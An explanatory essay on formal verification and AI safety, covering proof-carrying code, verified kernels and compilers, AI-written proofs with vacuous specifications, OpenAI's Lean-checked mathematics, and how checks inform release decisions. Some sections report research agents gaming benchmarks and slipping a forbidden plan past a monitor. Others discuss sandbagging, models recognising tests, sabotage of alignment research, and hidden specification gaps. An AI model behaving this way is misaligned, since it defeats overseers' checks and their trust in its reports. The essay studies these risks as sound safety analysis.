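George Necula developed proof-carrying code for people who have to run programs written by strangers. In an early demonstration, he and his colleague Peter Lee used packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. These run fastest inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty or malicious program can damage everything on the machine. Their method works like this:

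1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the message and write only to a small area of memory set aside for it.
2. The filter's author writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. A trusted program in the kernel reads the filter's instructions and computes the statement that must be true for the filter to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the author's proof establishes that statement.
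5. The kernel runs the filter at full speed, with no further checks.

Step 3 prevents the author from attaching a correct proof of something else. Suppose the filter has 16 memory slots, numbered 0 to 15, and picks one by dividing the message's length $L$ by 16 and taking the remainder. The trusted program computes the statement

$$\forall L \ge 0:\ 0 \le (L \bmod 16) \le 15$$

which has a very short proof. If an attacker changes the 16 in the filter to 32, the statement changes too. It is now false, because a message of length 20 would go to slot 20, so no proof of it will pass a sound checker.

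Necula and Lee reported that checking a filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Nobody had to trust the filter's author or read its code, so an AI could just as well have written it. Necula and Lee considered producing the proofs the main practical difficulty, and AI has since become much better at producing them.

### What people still have to trust

"The buck always stops somewhere", as the computer scientist Adam Chlipala puts it in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*. Someone who relies on a proof about a program usually still has to trust

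- the specification, which may leave out something important,
- the checker, which may accept a bad proof,
- the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor and may do so wrongly, and
- the hardware, which may not carry out those instructions as the proof assumes.

The proof checker is usually the least worrying of the components people have to trust. Chlipala points out that one proof assistant can check claims about machine code, network protocols and access rules, so people can examine its small core once and rely on it for many projects. Developers can also avoid trusting the compiler by proving properties of the machine instructions directly, as Necula and Lee did, or by using a verified compiler.

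Hardware is harder to account for in a proof. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, revealed in 2018, extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to do things, so a proof that ignores time can't rule them out. Chlipala proposes including time in the model and proving one theorem about the software and the processor together. That theorem would describe only which bytes come out when certain bytes go in. If engineers had made a crucial mistake in describing the processor's instructions, they would discover it when the proof failed. But a chip with a manufacturing defect could still behave differently from its design.

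Chlipala worries little about which specification to prove, because he thinks proving almost any theorem about what a program does will rule out the most common security holes. His example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. One could prove that it returns the shortest route, that it returns some route, or merely that it returns a list of points in the network. Even the last claim would be false if an attacker could take over the program by overflowing its memory.

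This is a good reason to expect modest specifications to improve security. It is much less reassuring for someone who wants a good route or suspects that the program's author is malicious, because a program can satisfy the weakest of these specifications and still send every driver the wrong way.

### How verified software has fared

Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel behave as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of lower-level code were correct. The kernel later withstood the hired attackers in DARPA's HACMS programme.

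Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, along with other C compilers. They generated random programs and compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions produced different outputs, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

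The wrong-code bugs that the researchers found in CompCert were in parts its developers hadn't verified. The developers then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. After about six years of processor time spent testing the new version, the researchers still hadn't found a program that it compiled wrongly. This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof because the same project produced both the verified and the unverified parts, so the difference is harder to explain by people who verify software being more careful than others.

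Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent with one another (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Some of the bugs could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven of the 16 were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

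A developer who uses verified software should therefore focus testing where the proof stops. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that did this and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### When an AI writes the program and the proof

Experts spent years on these systems, much of it on proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether AI could take over this work. They gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. A model usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. The mix of tasks also differed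 between languages, which may explain part of the gap.

Models have improved quickly at the narrower job of restoring missing hints to existing Dafny programs. Bursuc and colleagues say that success rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 per cent figure counts every program that at least one of several models could complete. The best single model completed about 89 per cent.

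Models have done worse on other tasks. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models added specifications to existing functions so that the tool VeriFast could verify them, and only 31.4 per cent passed. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave seven open-weight models 11 problems in ordinary language. Without extra help, five of the models produced no verified programs, and the best model solved six problems.

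A verifier can also accept most of a model's programs without proving much about them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published system in which a model writes programs in Dafny. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, the part that states what must be true of the output. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification.

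The model wasn't necessarily cheating, since the example in its prompt, copied from the published system, had no postcondition either. Dafny also proved some properties of these programs, such as that they eventually finish. If Chlipala is right, such proofs are useful for security. But without a postcondition, a program meant to find the largest number in a list could pass the check by always returning 0.

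Adding a postcondition doesn't help if it is too weak. In another of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, the specification for finding the largest number requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives an even weaker condition, that the length of a list is at least zero, which is true of every list.

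Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the separate specification. Even so, 11 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 15 per cent failed on a set of programming-contest problems. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though a failed test could also come from a fault in the test or in the conversion from Dafny to Rust. On the contest problems, the system's overall success rate was only 7.8 per cent. The best published figure was 5.5 per cent, for GPT-5.5, but the two systems didn't have the same number of attempts. Newer models may do better.

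An AI can also write a specification that copies a bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Most of them did not let the faulty program pass. When one did, it was usually because the faulty code had misled the model about the program's purpose, rather than because the specification was merely weak. For GPT-5.5, this was the reason in 82 per cent of such cases.

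Researchers often miss these problems because, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes, most of them judge a specification by whether a given program satisfies it. If the program is wrong, a specification that it satisfies may be wrong too. A better check is to run the postcondition as a test on both right and wrong answers. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good postcondition would accept 7 and reject 0. This takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of wrong answer that somebody thought to try. It would also help if people wrote the specification, or at least agreed on it, before the AI wrote any code.

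### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should suit this approach even better than code, because the specification is a theorem statement, which mathematicians are used to reading. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, with proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instances of "sorry", which Lean users write where they have skipped a step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

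OpenAI was less thorough in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

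Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in its own audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. We can't infer an error rate from the three withdrawals, because nobody had checked most of the manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but worried about the ones without Lean proofs.

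Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof. Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes one expert who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

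A result with a Lean proof still needs checking, because the Lean version may not match the written proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to the company's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean version in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. In one place, the written proof needs control of four more derivatives of a function than the result does, while the Lean version needs five more and therefore proves something weaker.

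They illustrate the danger with a simpler example. The polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They wrote a bad proof of this, which claimed that $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$. That can't be right, because at $x = 0$ the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. They asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted it, although the argument that it was supposed to verify was wrong.

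A reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof, as long as the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. In the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

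Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. As with Rice's theorem, people can still check a particular translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker meant to make such checks easier by matching named definitions and steps in the formal proof with those in a detailed written one. The checker can show a reader which parts to compare, but it can't establish that the two arguments are the same.

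None of this helps outsiders check a proof they can't see. Later in October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. The Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme first aimed to demonstrate a verifying gatekeeper, but has since moved towards verifying what AI agents write. On 28 November 2025, ARIA explained the first big change, dropping its search for a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this.

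Dalrymple wanted the programme's tools to cover a wider range of software and hardware instead. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and AI is making it possible for more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

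In the second programme thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann made cybersecurity the first application. The programme aims to have large numbers of AI agents produce verified software much faster than people can, and it is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann expects that as proofs get easier, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, so she wants tools that show people the hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them, which makes sense given where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

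In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme's research area, which Dalrymple set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), into a broader one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The agency says that the original remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected.

The programme's new aim, a verified firewall, is more modest than its first. It is a product that engineers can specify and attack, and it is useful even if no AI company changes how it releases its models. But it wouldn't show that a powerful general-purpose AI can act safely behind a gatekeeper.

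### Work that can't come with a proof

Output proofs work well for code and mathematics because people can often state precisely what they want, and the checker can examine the whole product. Much of what people want from advanced AI can't be specified or checked so completely. If a developer asks an AI which of five safety methods to fund next year, the AI could prove that it added up the budget correctly, but not that the method it recommends will turn out to be the most useful. The quality of advice to a patient or a government likewise depends on facts and values that nobody has fully written down.

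Proofs about long-running action are difficult for another reason. An agent that buys supplies for a company over a year makes thousands of decisions, and their effects depend on what suppliers and competitors do in response. Its developer could prove that a payment system never lets it spend more than £10,000 a day. This would limit the damage, but the agent could still buy the wrong things. Proving that its purchases will turn out well would require an adequate model of the market.

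Even for code, a proof covers the program, not the AI's reasons for writing it. An AI that writes the specification, the program and the proof could leave a gap in the specification to exploit later, and a working proof checker would still accept the result. People can reduce this risk by writing the specification themselves or paying others to look for gaps. Ammann's list of the programme's open questions includes how much formal methods can gain from AI, given that the gain still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

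In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but says it can't replace work on the safety of general AI. He argues that people will keep using machine learning for the jobs it does better, and that someone will still have to deal with the risks of those uses.

Supporters can accept this and still want verified infrastructure, as Omohundro does. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security depended partly on how well its software could resist them. Better-protected software helps against any attacker, including an AI whose developer took no precautions, and defenders don't need to know whether that AI is aligned. This is a strong reason to verify power-grid controllers and firewalls now. It doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, because an AI can also do harm in ways no firewall would stop, such as persuading an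 engineer to let it in.

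## What verification contributes when success does not depend on it

Checking a system that is already safe doesn't make it safer. But developers seldom know which of their systems are safe, and a check can change which systems they release, how they train the next ones and whom they can persuade that a system is safe. So even someone who agrees with Carlsmith that relying on unverified systems can succeed has reasons to want verification.

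### Deciding which systems to release

Suppose developers build 1,000 AI systems, and 100 of them are bad, meaning they lack a required property. A check flags 80 per cent of the bad systems and 5 per cent of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |

If the developers release every system, 10 per cent of the released systems are bad. If they release only the ones that pass, 20 out of 875 are bad, or 2.3 per cent. But they also hold back 45 good systems, 4.5 per cent of the total, and nobody benefits from those.

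Whether this is a good exchange depends on $B$, the benefit of releasing a good system, and $H$, the loss from releasing a bad one. Releasing everything is worth an average of $0.9B - 0.1H$ per system built, releasing only the systems that pass is worth $0.855B - 0.02H$, and releasing nothing is worth zero.

If the loss is nine times the benefit, releasing everything gains nothing on average, while releasing only the systems that pass gains $0.675B$. The developers should release even the flagged systems if the loss is less than about 0.56 times the benefit, and hold back even the ones that pass if it is more than about 43 times the benefit. In both cases the check is useless for this decision, because no result would change what the developers should do.

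The loss from a catastrophe might be a million times the benefit. Eight checks of this quality would bring the risk low enough if their errors were independent, although about a third of the good systems would fail at least one. But if all eight rely on how a system behaves in tests, a system that recognises tests could pass them all.

Developers also need to know how good the check is. They can plant known faults and count how many it catches. If it catches 16 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent, so between 0.7 and 4.9 per cent of the systems that pass could be bad. Planted faults may also be easier to catch than accidental ones.

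A check can miss a serious fault that nobody thought to plant. After incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that look for such behaviour directly. In one, the model is given a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the permitted targets, so it can either give up or break the rules. These tests should help catch the same fault next time, but Anthropic says it is still hard to find the most worrying behaviour reliably before release.

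### Using a check to build the property in

Carlsmith points out that being able to tell whether an output has a property is often important for getting outputs that have it. Engineers develop a solar cell by building one, measuring how much power it produces and changing the design until it works. Training a neural network is similar, with scores in place of measurements. If nobody can score the outputs for honesty, training has no honesty score to improve, so it may be hard to make an honest system.

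Carlsmith proposed a stronger version of this link in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023). Sandbagging means performing worse than one can, whether on purpose or not. According to the hypothesis, if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether the task has been done, they can nearly always get the model to do it with existing training methods.

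His example, borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a computer that its owner doesn't know how to hack. Only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen. Suppose a model can hack the computer but would hate to. If the hypothesis is right, the owner can probably train the model to produce the banana anyway.

The main argument in favour is that the model already has the necessary knowledge, and training can reward any small step towards using it. A human spy can do good work for an employer while staying loyal to somebody else, but as Shulman observes, nobody rewires the spy's brain each time the spy helps or hinders the project.

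The main difficulty is that training can only reward a success that occurs. If the model deliberately makes only useless attempts, and the owner doesn't know what a good attempt looks like, there is nothing to reward. Carlsmith suggests that the model may still decide against sandbagging, because it may not be sure whether people, or other AIs helping them, already know how to do the task. If they do, they can train it on correct examples, which might change the motives it was trying to protect.

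Carlsmith recognised that this answer is weaker than it first appears, because it relies on the model's uncertainty, whereas the hypothesis seems to rely on training. A model that could coordinate with the other AIs, or guess what people know, might take the gamble. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and he allowed for rare exceptions. Success at a hacking test shows that a model can hack, but if people can't identify the exceptions in advance, failure doesn't show that it can't.

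There is better evidence for the more modest idea that good checks help developers fix faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced several kinds of failure in language models, including political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tackled ten faults in small open models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

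For each fault, the researchers chose between three and five benchmarks, or standard tests. Five agents then worked in parallel, each repeating the same steps for up to 48 hours:

1. The agent reads about earlier methods and proposes a new one.
2. A monitor reads the agent's code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
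4. A separate program scores the result, and disqualifies it if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agent posts the score where the other agents can see it.

The score for a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

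A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. This gave the agents a reason to fix the fault in general instead of doing well on one test.

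According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it was no longer an entirely independent test of the chosen methods. For an independent test they used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better on Petri than untrained models for almost every fault, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

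Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven faults they worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. But much of the agents' advantage may have come from being able to see a score and try again, which makes the result more interesting as evidence about checking.

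The study covered only faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, and a method could have damaged abilities they didn't measure.

### When training teaches a system to pass

Using a check in training can also make the check worse evidence. Carlsmith warns that if developers reward an AI for behaviour they have misjudged, such as a lie they failed to notice, they may give it bad motives that show up later in more dangerous situations.

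Suppose the developers of the 1,000 systems retrain all 125 flagged systems until they pass, then release everything. The 45 good systems among those flagged are still good. Of the 80 bad ones, retraining fixes half, and the other 40 learn only to pass the check. Together with the 20 bad systems that the check missed, that makes 60 bad systems out of 1,000, or 6 per cent. This is better than the 10 per cent they would release without a check, but much worse than the 2.3 per cent they would get by holding back the flagged systems. Since every system has now passed, the check can no longer help to find the 60.

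If training mends a share $m$ of the flagged bad systems, the bad share of the released systems is

$$0.10 - 0.08m$$

To get this down to 2.3 per cent, training would have to fix about 96 per cent of them. But retraining also lets 940 good systems reach users instead of 855. With both effects counted, retraining that works half the time is better than holding systems back only if the loss from a bad system is less than about 2.1 times the benefit of a good one. That might be true of a chatbot that is sometimes too wordy, but not of one that might help somebody build a weapon.

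Similarly, when Chen and colleagues gave their agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some checks out of training, so that those checks still provide independent evidence about the finished system.

Research agents can also learn to pass a check without doing what it is meant to ensure. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method for another chance at a higher score. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Among these cases, only resubmissions reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported.

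The true rate could be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

### Extending trust to AI labour

As AIs do more of the work, people will have to rely on some of them to check others. Carlsmith calls the task of building this trust "epistemic bootstrapping", a term he takes from Shulman. People start with what they can check themselves and use it to establish that an AI is reliable at some kind of work. They then use that AI to help check things they couldn't check before.

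Computer security could work like this:

1. People can confirm that a reported security hole is real by using it to break into a test computer.
2. If the hypothesis about sandbagging is right, they can therefore train an AI to find such holes, even if it would rather not help.
3. With that AI's help, they can judge programs that are too long for them to review alone.
4. They can then train another AI to write long, secure programs, and use those programs to check something harder still.

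In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith uses $S$ for the tasks people can check unaided, $S^+$ for those they can check with help from AIs that do the tasks in $S$, and so on.

Much of the difficulty is in the third step. When the AI reports a hole, people can confirm it, but when it reports that a program has none, they have to rely on its report. An AI that wanted to leave a hole open could choose not to report it. People can test the AI by planting holes, but it might recognise the planted ones.

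People can also spot-check the AI's verdicts. Suppose an AI reviews 100,000 short programs, and experts carefully examine a random 300 of them and agree with every verdict. By the rule of three, the AI is probably wrong about at most 1 per cent of the programs. That could still mean 1,000 wrong verdicts, but the bound is useful, and the experts had to read only 0.3 per cent of the programs to get it.

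The reasons for trusting a checker shouldn't depend on the thing it checks. For example, a calculator is a good check on an AI's factoring because the calculator's reliability doesn't depend on the AI. A second copy of the same AI would be a worse check because it might make the same mistakes or help the first copy hide them.

Chen and colleagues tried one step of this kind on a more powerful system. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet on a general index of ability. The early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72 per cent.

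This is encouraging, because a weaker model made a stronger one behave better on the measured faults. But both figures come from Petri, and Sonnet was optimizing for the Petri score, so the comparison may overstate how well its method works. Anyone relying on this result is trusting Petri at least as much as Sonnet.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes how a longer chain, in which each generation of AI helps align the next, could fail. An AI might sabotage the research, or people and AIs might fail to find a solution. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, convincing research that contains a serious error neither people nor AIs notice. People would then go ahead, wrongly believing they had succeeded, whereas they would at least know they had failed if they had found no solution.

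The paper argues that this is a real danger because alignment research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success, many of which are hard to supervise. Spot checks don't help much with such tasks. If experts can't tell a good safety argument from a subtly bad one, their agreement with an AI on 300 arguments might show only that the same arguments persuade them both.

Carlsmith suspects that people with AI help could recognise some of the products they want most, such as a working cancer cure or solar cell, by the standards they normally use. They would also need some reason to trust the process, in case the AI had faked the data or tampered with the instruments. He accepts that other work may be in fields so new that people couldn't judge it even with AI help. The order in which people hand over work therefore matters, and an AI's good record at finding security holes is little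 evidence that its plan for training a superintelligence is sound.

### Convincing people who don't trust the developer

A developer may have excellent reasons to think its system is safe and still be unable to convince a rival. That can matter even when both companies are honest. Suppose they could agree to hold back any system that fails some safety standard. If both keep the agreement, each gains 5. If only one keeps it, that company loses 10 to the cheat, and a company that refuses to sign gets nothing. When the chance that the other side will comply is $q$, signing and complying is worthwhile if

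$$5q - 10(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{2}{3}$$

If each company thinks there is an even chance that the other will comply, neither signs, even if both would have complied. If an audit passes 95 per cent of companies that comply and 20 per cent of those that cheat, a pass by the rival raises $q$ from 50 to about 83 per cent, and signing becomes worthwhile. Both companies already had the right property, but they needed a way to show it before they could reach an agreement.

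Formal proofs suit this purpose because outsiders can check them. One of Ammann's examples in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a limit on computation in a training run, where each company or government could prove that its computing cluster stayed within the limit. She says it is harder to convince a rival with test results, at least without sharing commercially or strategically sensitive data.

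Ammann adds that some of these could be zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another of a fact while revealing nothing else. For example, suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Bob, who is colour-blind. Bob shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Bob can therefore be confident that the colours differ, although he never learns which ball is red.

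A proof about one cluster wouldn't reveal a second cluster that the company had kept secret, or show that the agreed limit was low enough to keep anyone safe. Nobody can currently write a formal statement of "this model is aligned" for a company to prove, so outsiders have to examine weaker evidence for that claim.

What an audit shows depends on what the auditors check. METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports mainly assessed whether the company's evidence and arguments supported its conclusions. An auditor could instead check whether a company had followed its own safety policy, but a company can fully comply with a weak policy. A law requiring audits would therefore achieve little if it let companies choose an undemanding standard and had auditors check only whether they met it.

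Embedded evaluators, such as Apollo's team at OpenAI, may be able to see what a company's report leaves out. If a developer runs 20 tests and reports only the 15 that went well, an evaluator with access to the logs can see the five that went badly. But even if Apollo confirmed all four of the claims it agreed to assess, that wouldn't show that OpenAI's models are safe for every use.

Evaluators inside a company also depend on it for access, and they may come to see things as the company does. Outsiders can therefore discount a favourable report, but an unfavourable one is more convincing because the evaluators had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

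### What people learn by writing a specification

Writing a specification can be useful even if nobody ever proves that a program meets it. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, a 2015 article in Communications of the ACM, Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who created the specification language TLA+, says the main reason to write a *formal* specification is to be able to check it with software tools. Engineers usually start for that reason, he says, and realise "only afterward" that the writing helps them think better, which improves their designs. This is a more limited claim than the one people sometimes credit to him, that most of the value of formal methods lies in getting programmers to write specifications down.

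Lamport values writing for its own sake, but he doesn't think it has to be formal. He estimates that a couple of ordinary sentences are enough to specify 95 per cent of the code programmers write. Formal specifications are for harder cases, such as systems in which several programs run at once. He once needed a slightly modified version of a standard algorithm for finding which parts of a network are connected. The changes looked simple, but it took him a full day to write the algorithm in TLA+, check it, and get it right. He wasn't sure that ordinary debugging would have found all the mistakes.

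He used a model checker. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Write Software With Mathematical Perfection* (2022), Lamport explains that a model checker tries everything that could happen in a small version of a system. This is much less work than a proof, though a proof can cover a system of any size.

The coding agent and its gatekeeper show how both the writing and the checking can help. To stop the agent from emptying files as well as deleting them, a developer might require every file outside the folder $F$ to have the same contents before and after the session:

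$$\forall f \notin F:\ \text{contents}_{\text{after}}(f) = \text{contents}_{\text{before}}(f)$$

But this also forbids the agent from installing a tool the user has asked for or writing temporary files in the usual place. The developer now has to decide which exceptions to allow, a decision they would have faced anyway, perhaps after a customer complained.

A model checker can then find mistakes in the gatekeeper's design. Suppose that the agent asks to delete a file in a subfolder called "notes", and that the gatekeeper works in two steps, first checking where the file is and then deleting it. Meanwhile, another program replaces "notes" with a link to a folder somewhere else on the disk. There are three possible orders:

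- If the link appears before the check, the gatekeeper sees where it leads and refuses.
- If the link appears after the deletion, the gatekeeper has already deleted the right file.
- If the link appears between the check and the deletion, the gatekeeper deletes a file outside the project.

Ordinary tests could easily miss the harmful order if the gap between the two steps lasts only a fraction of a second, but a model checker tries all three orders. It would be better to find the problem before trying to prove that the gatekeeper works, since a proof that assumed no other program was running would miss it too.

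Lamport's evidence comes from his own programming and from helping engineers, not from a controlled comparison. He says he doesn't write safety-critical programs, and he declines to promise that specifications save time. He expects a specification to be useless if it is forced on a programmer who thinks it a waste of effort. This is a problem for any regulator who wants to require specifications, because companies could produce them as carelessly as other paperwork.

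Vague requirements are another problem, common in AI safety. Lamport argues that they call for more thought. His example is a program meant to line up formulas the way the user intended. He couldn't specify users' intentions precisely, so he wrote six rules that approximated them. The program still doesn't always do the right thing, but he found six rules much easier to understand and correct than 850 lines of code.

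A developer could try the same with honesty. A first rule might be that the model never states anything it has good reason to think false. People would soon point out that this forbids writing fiction and allows misleading answers made up entirely of true statements. Finding these problems is useful, and the developer can do it before training anything. But nobody can put rules directly into the weights of a neural network the way Lamport could put his six rules into his program. The developer would have to train the model to follow the rules and then measure how often it broke them.
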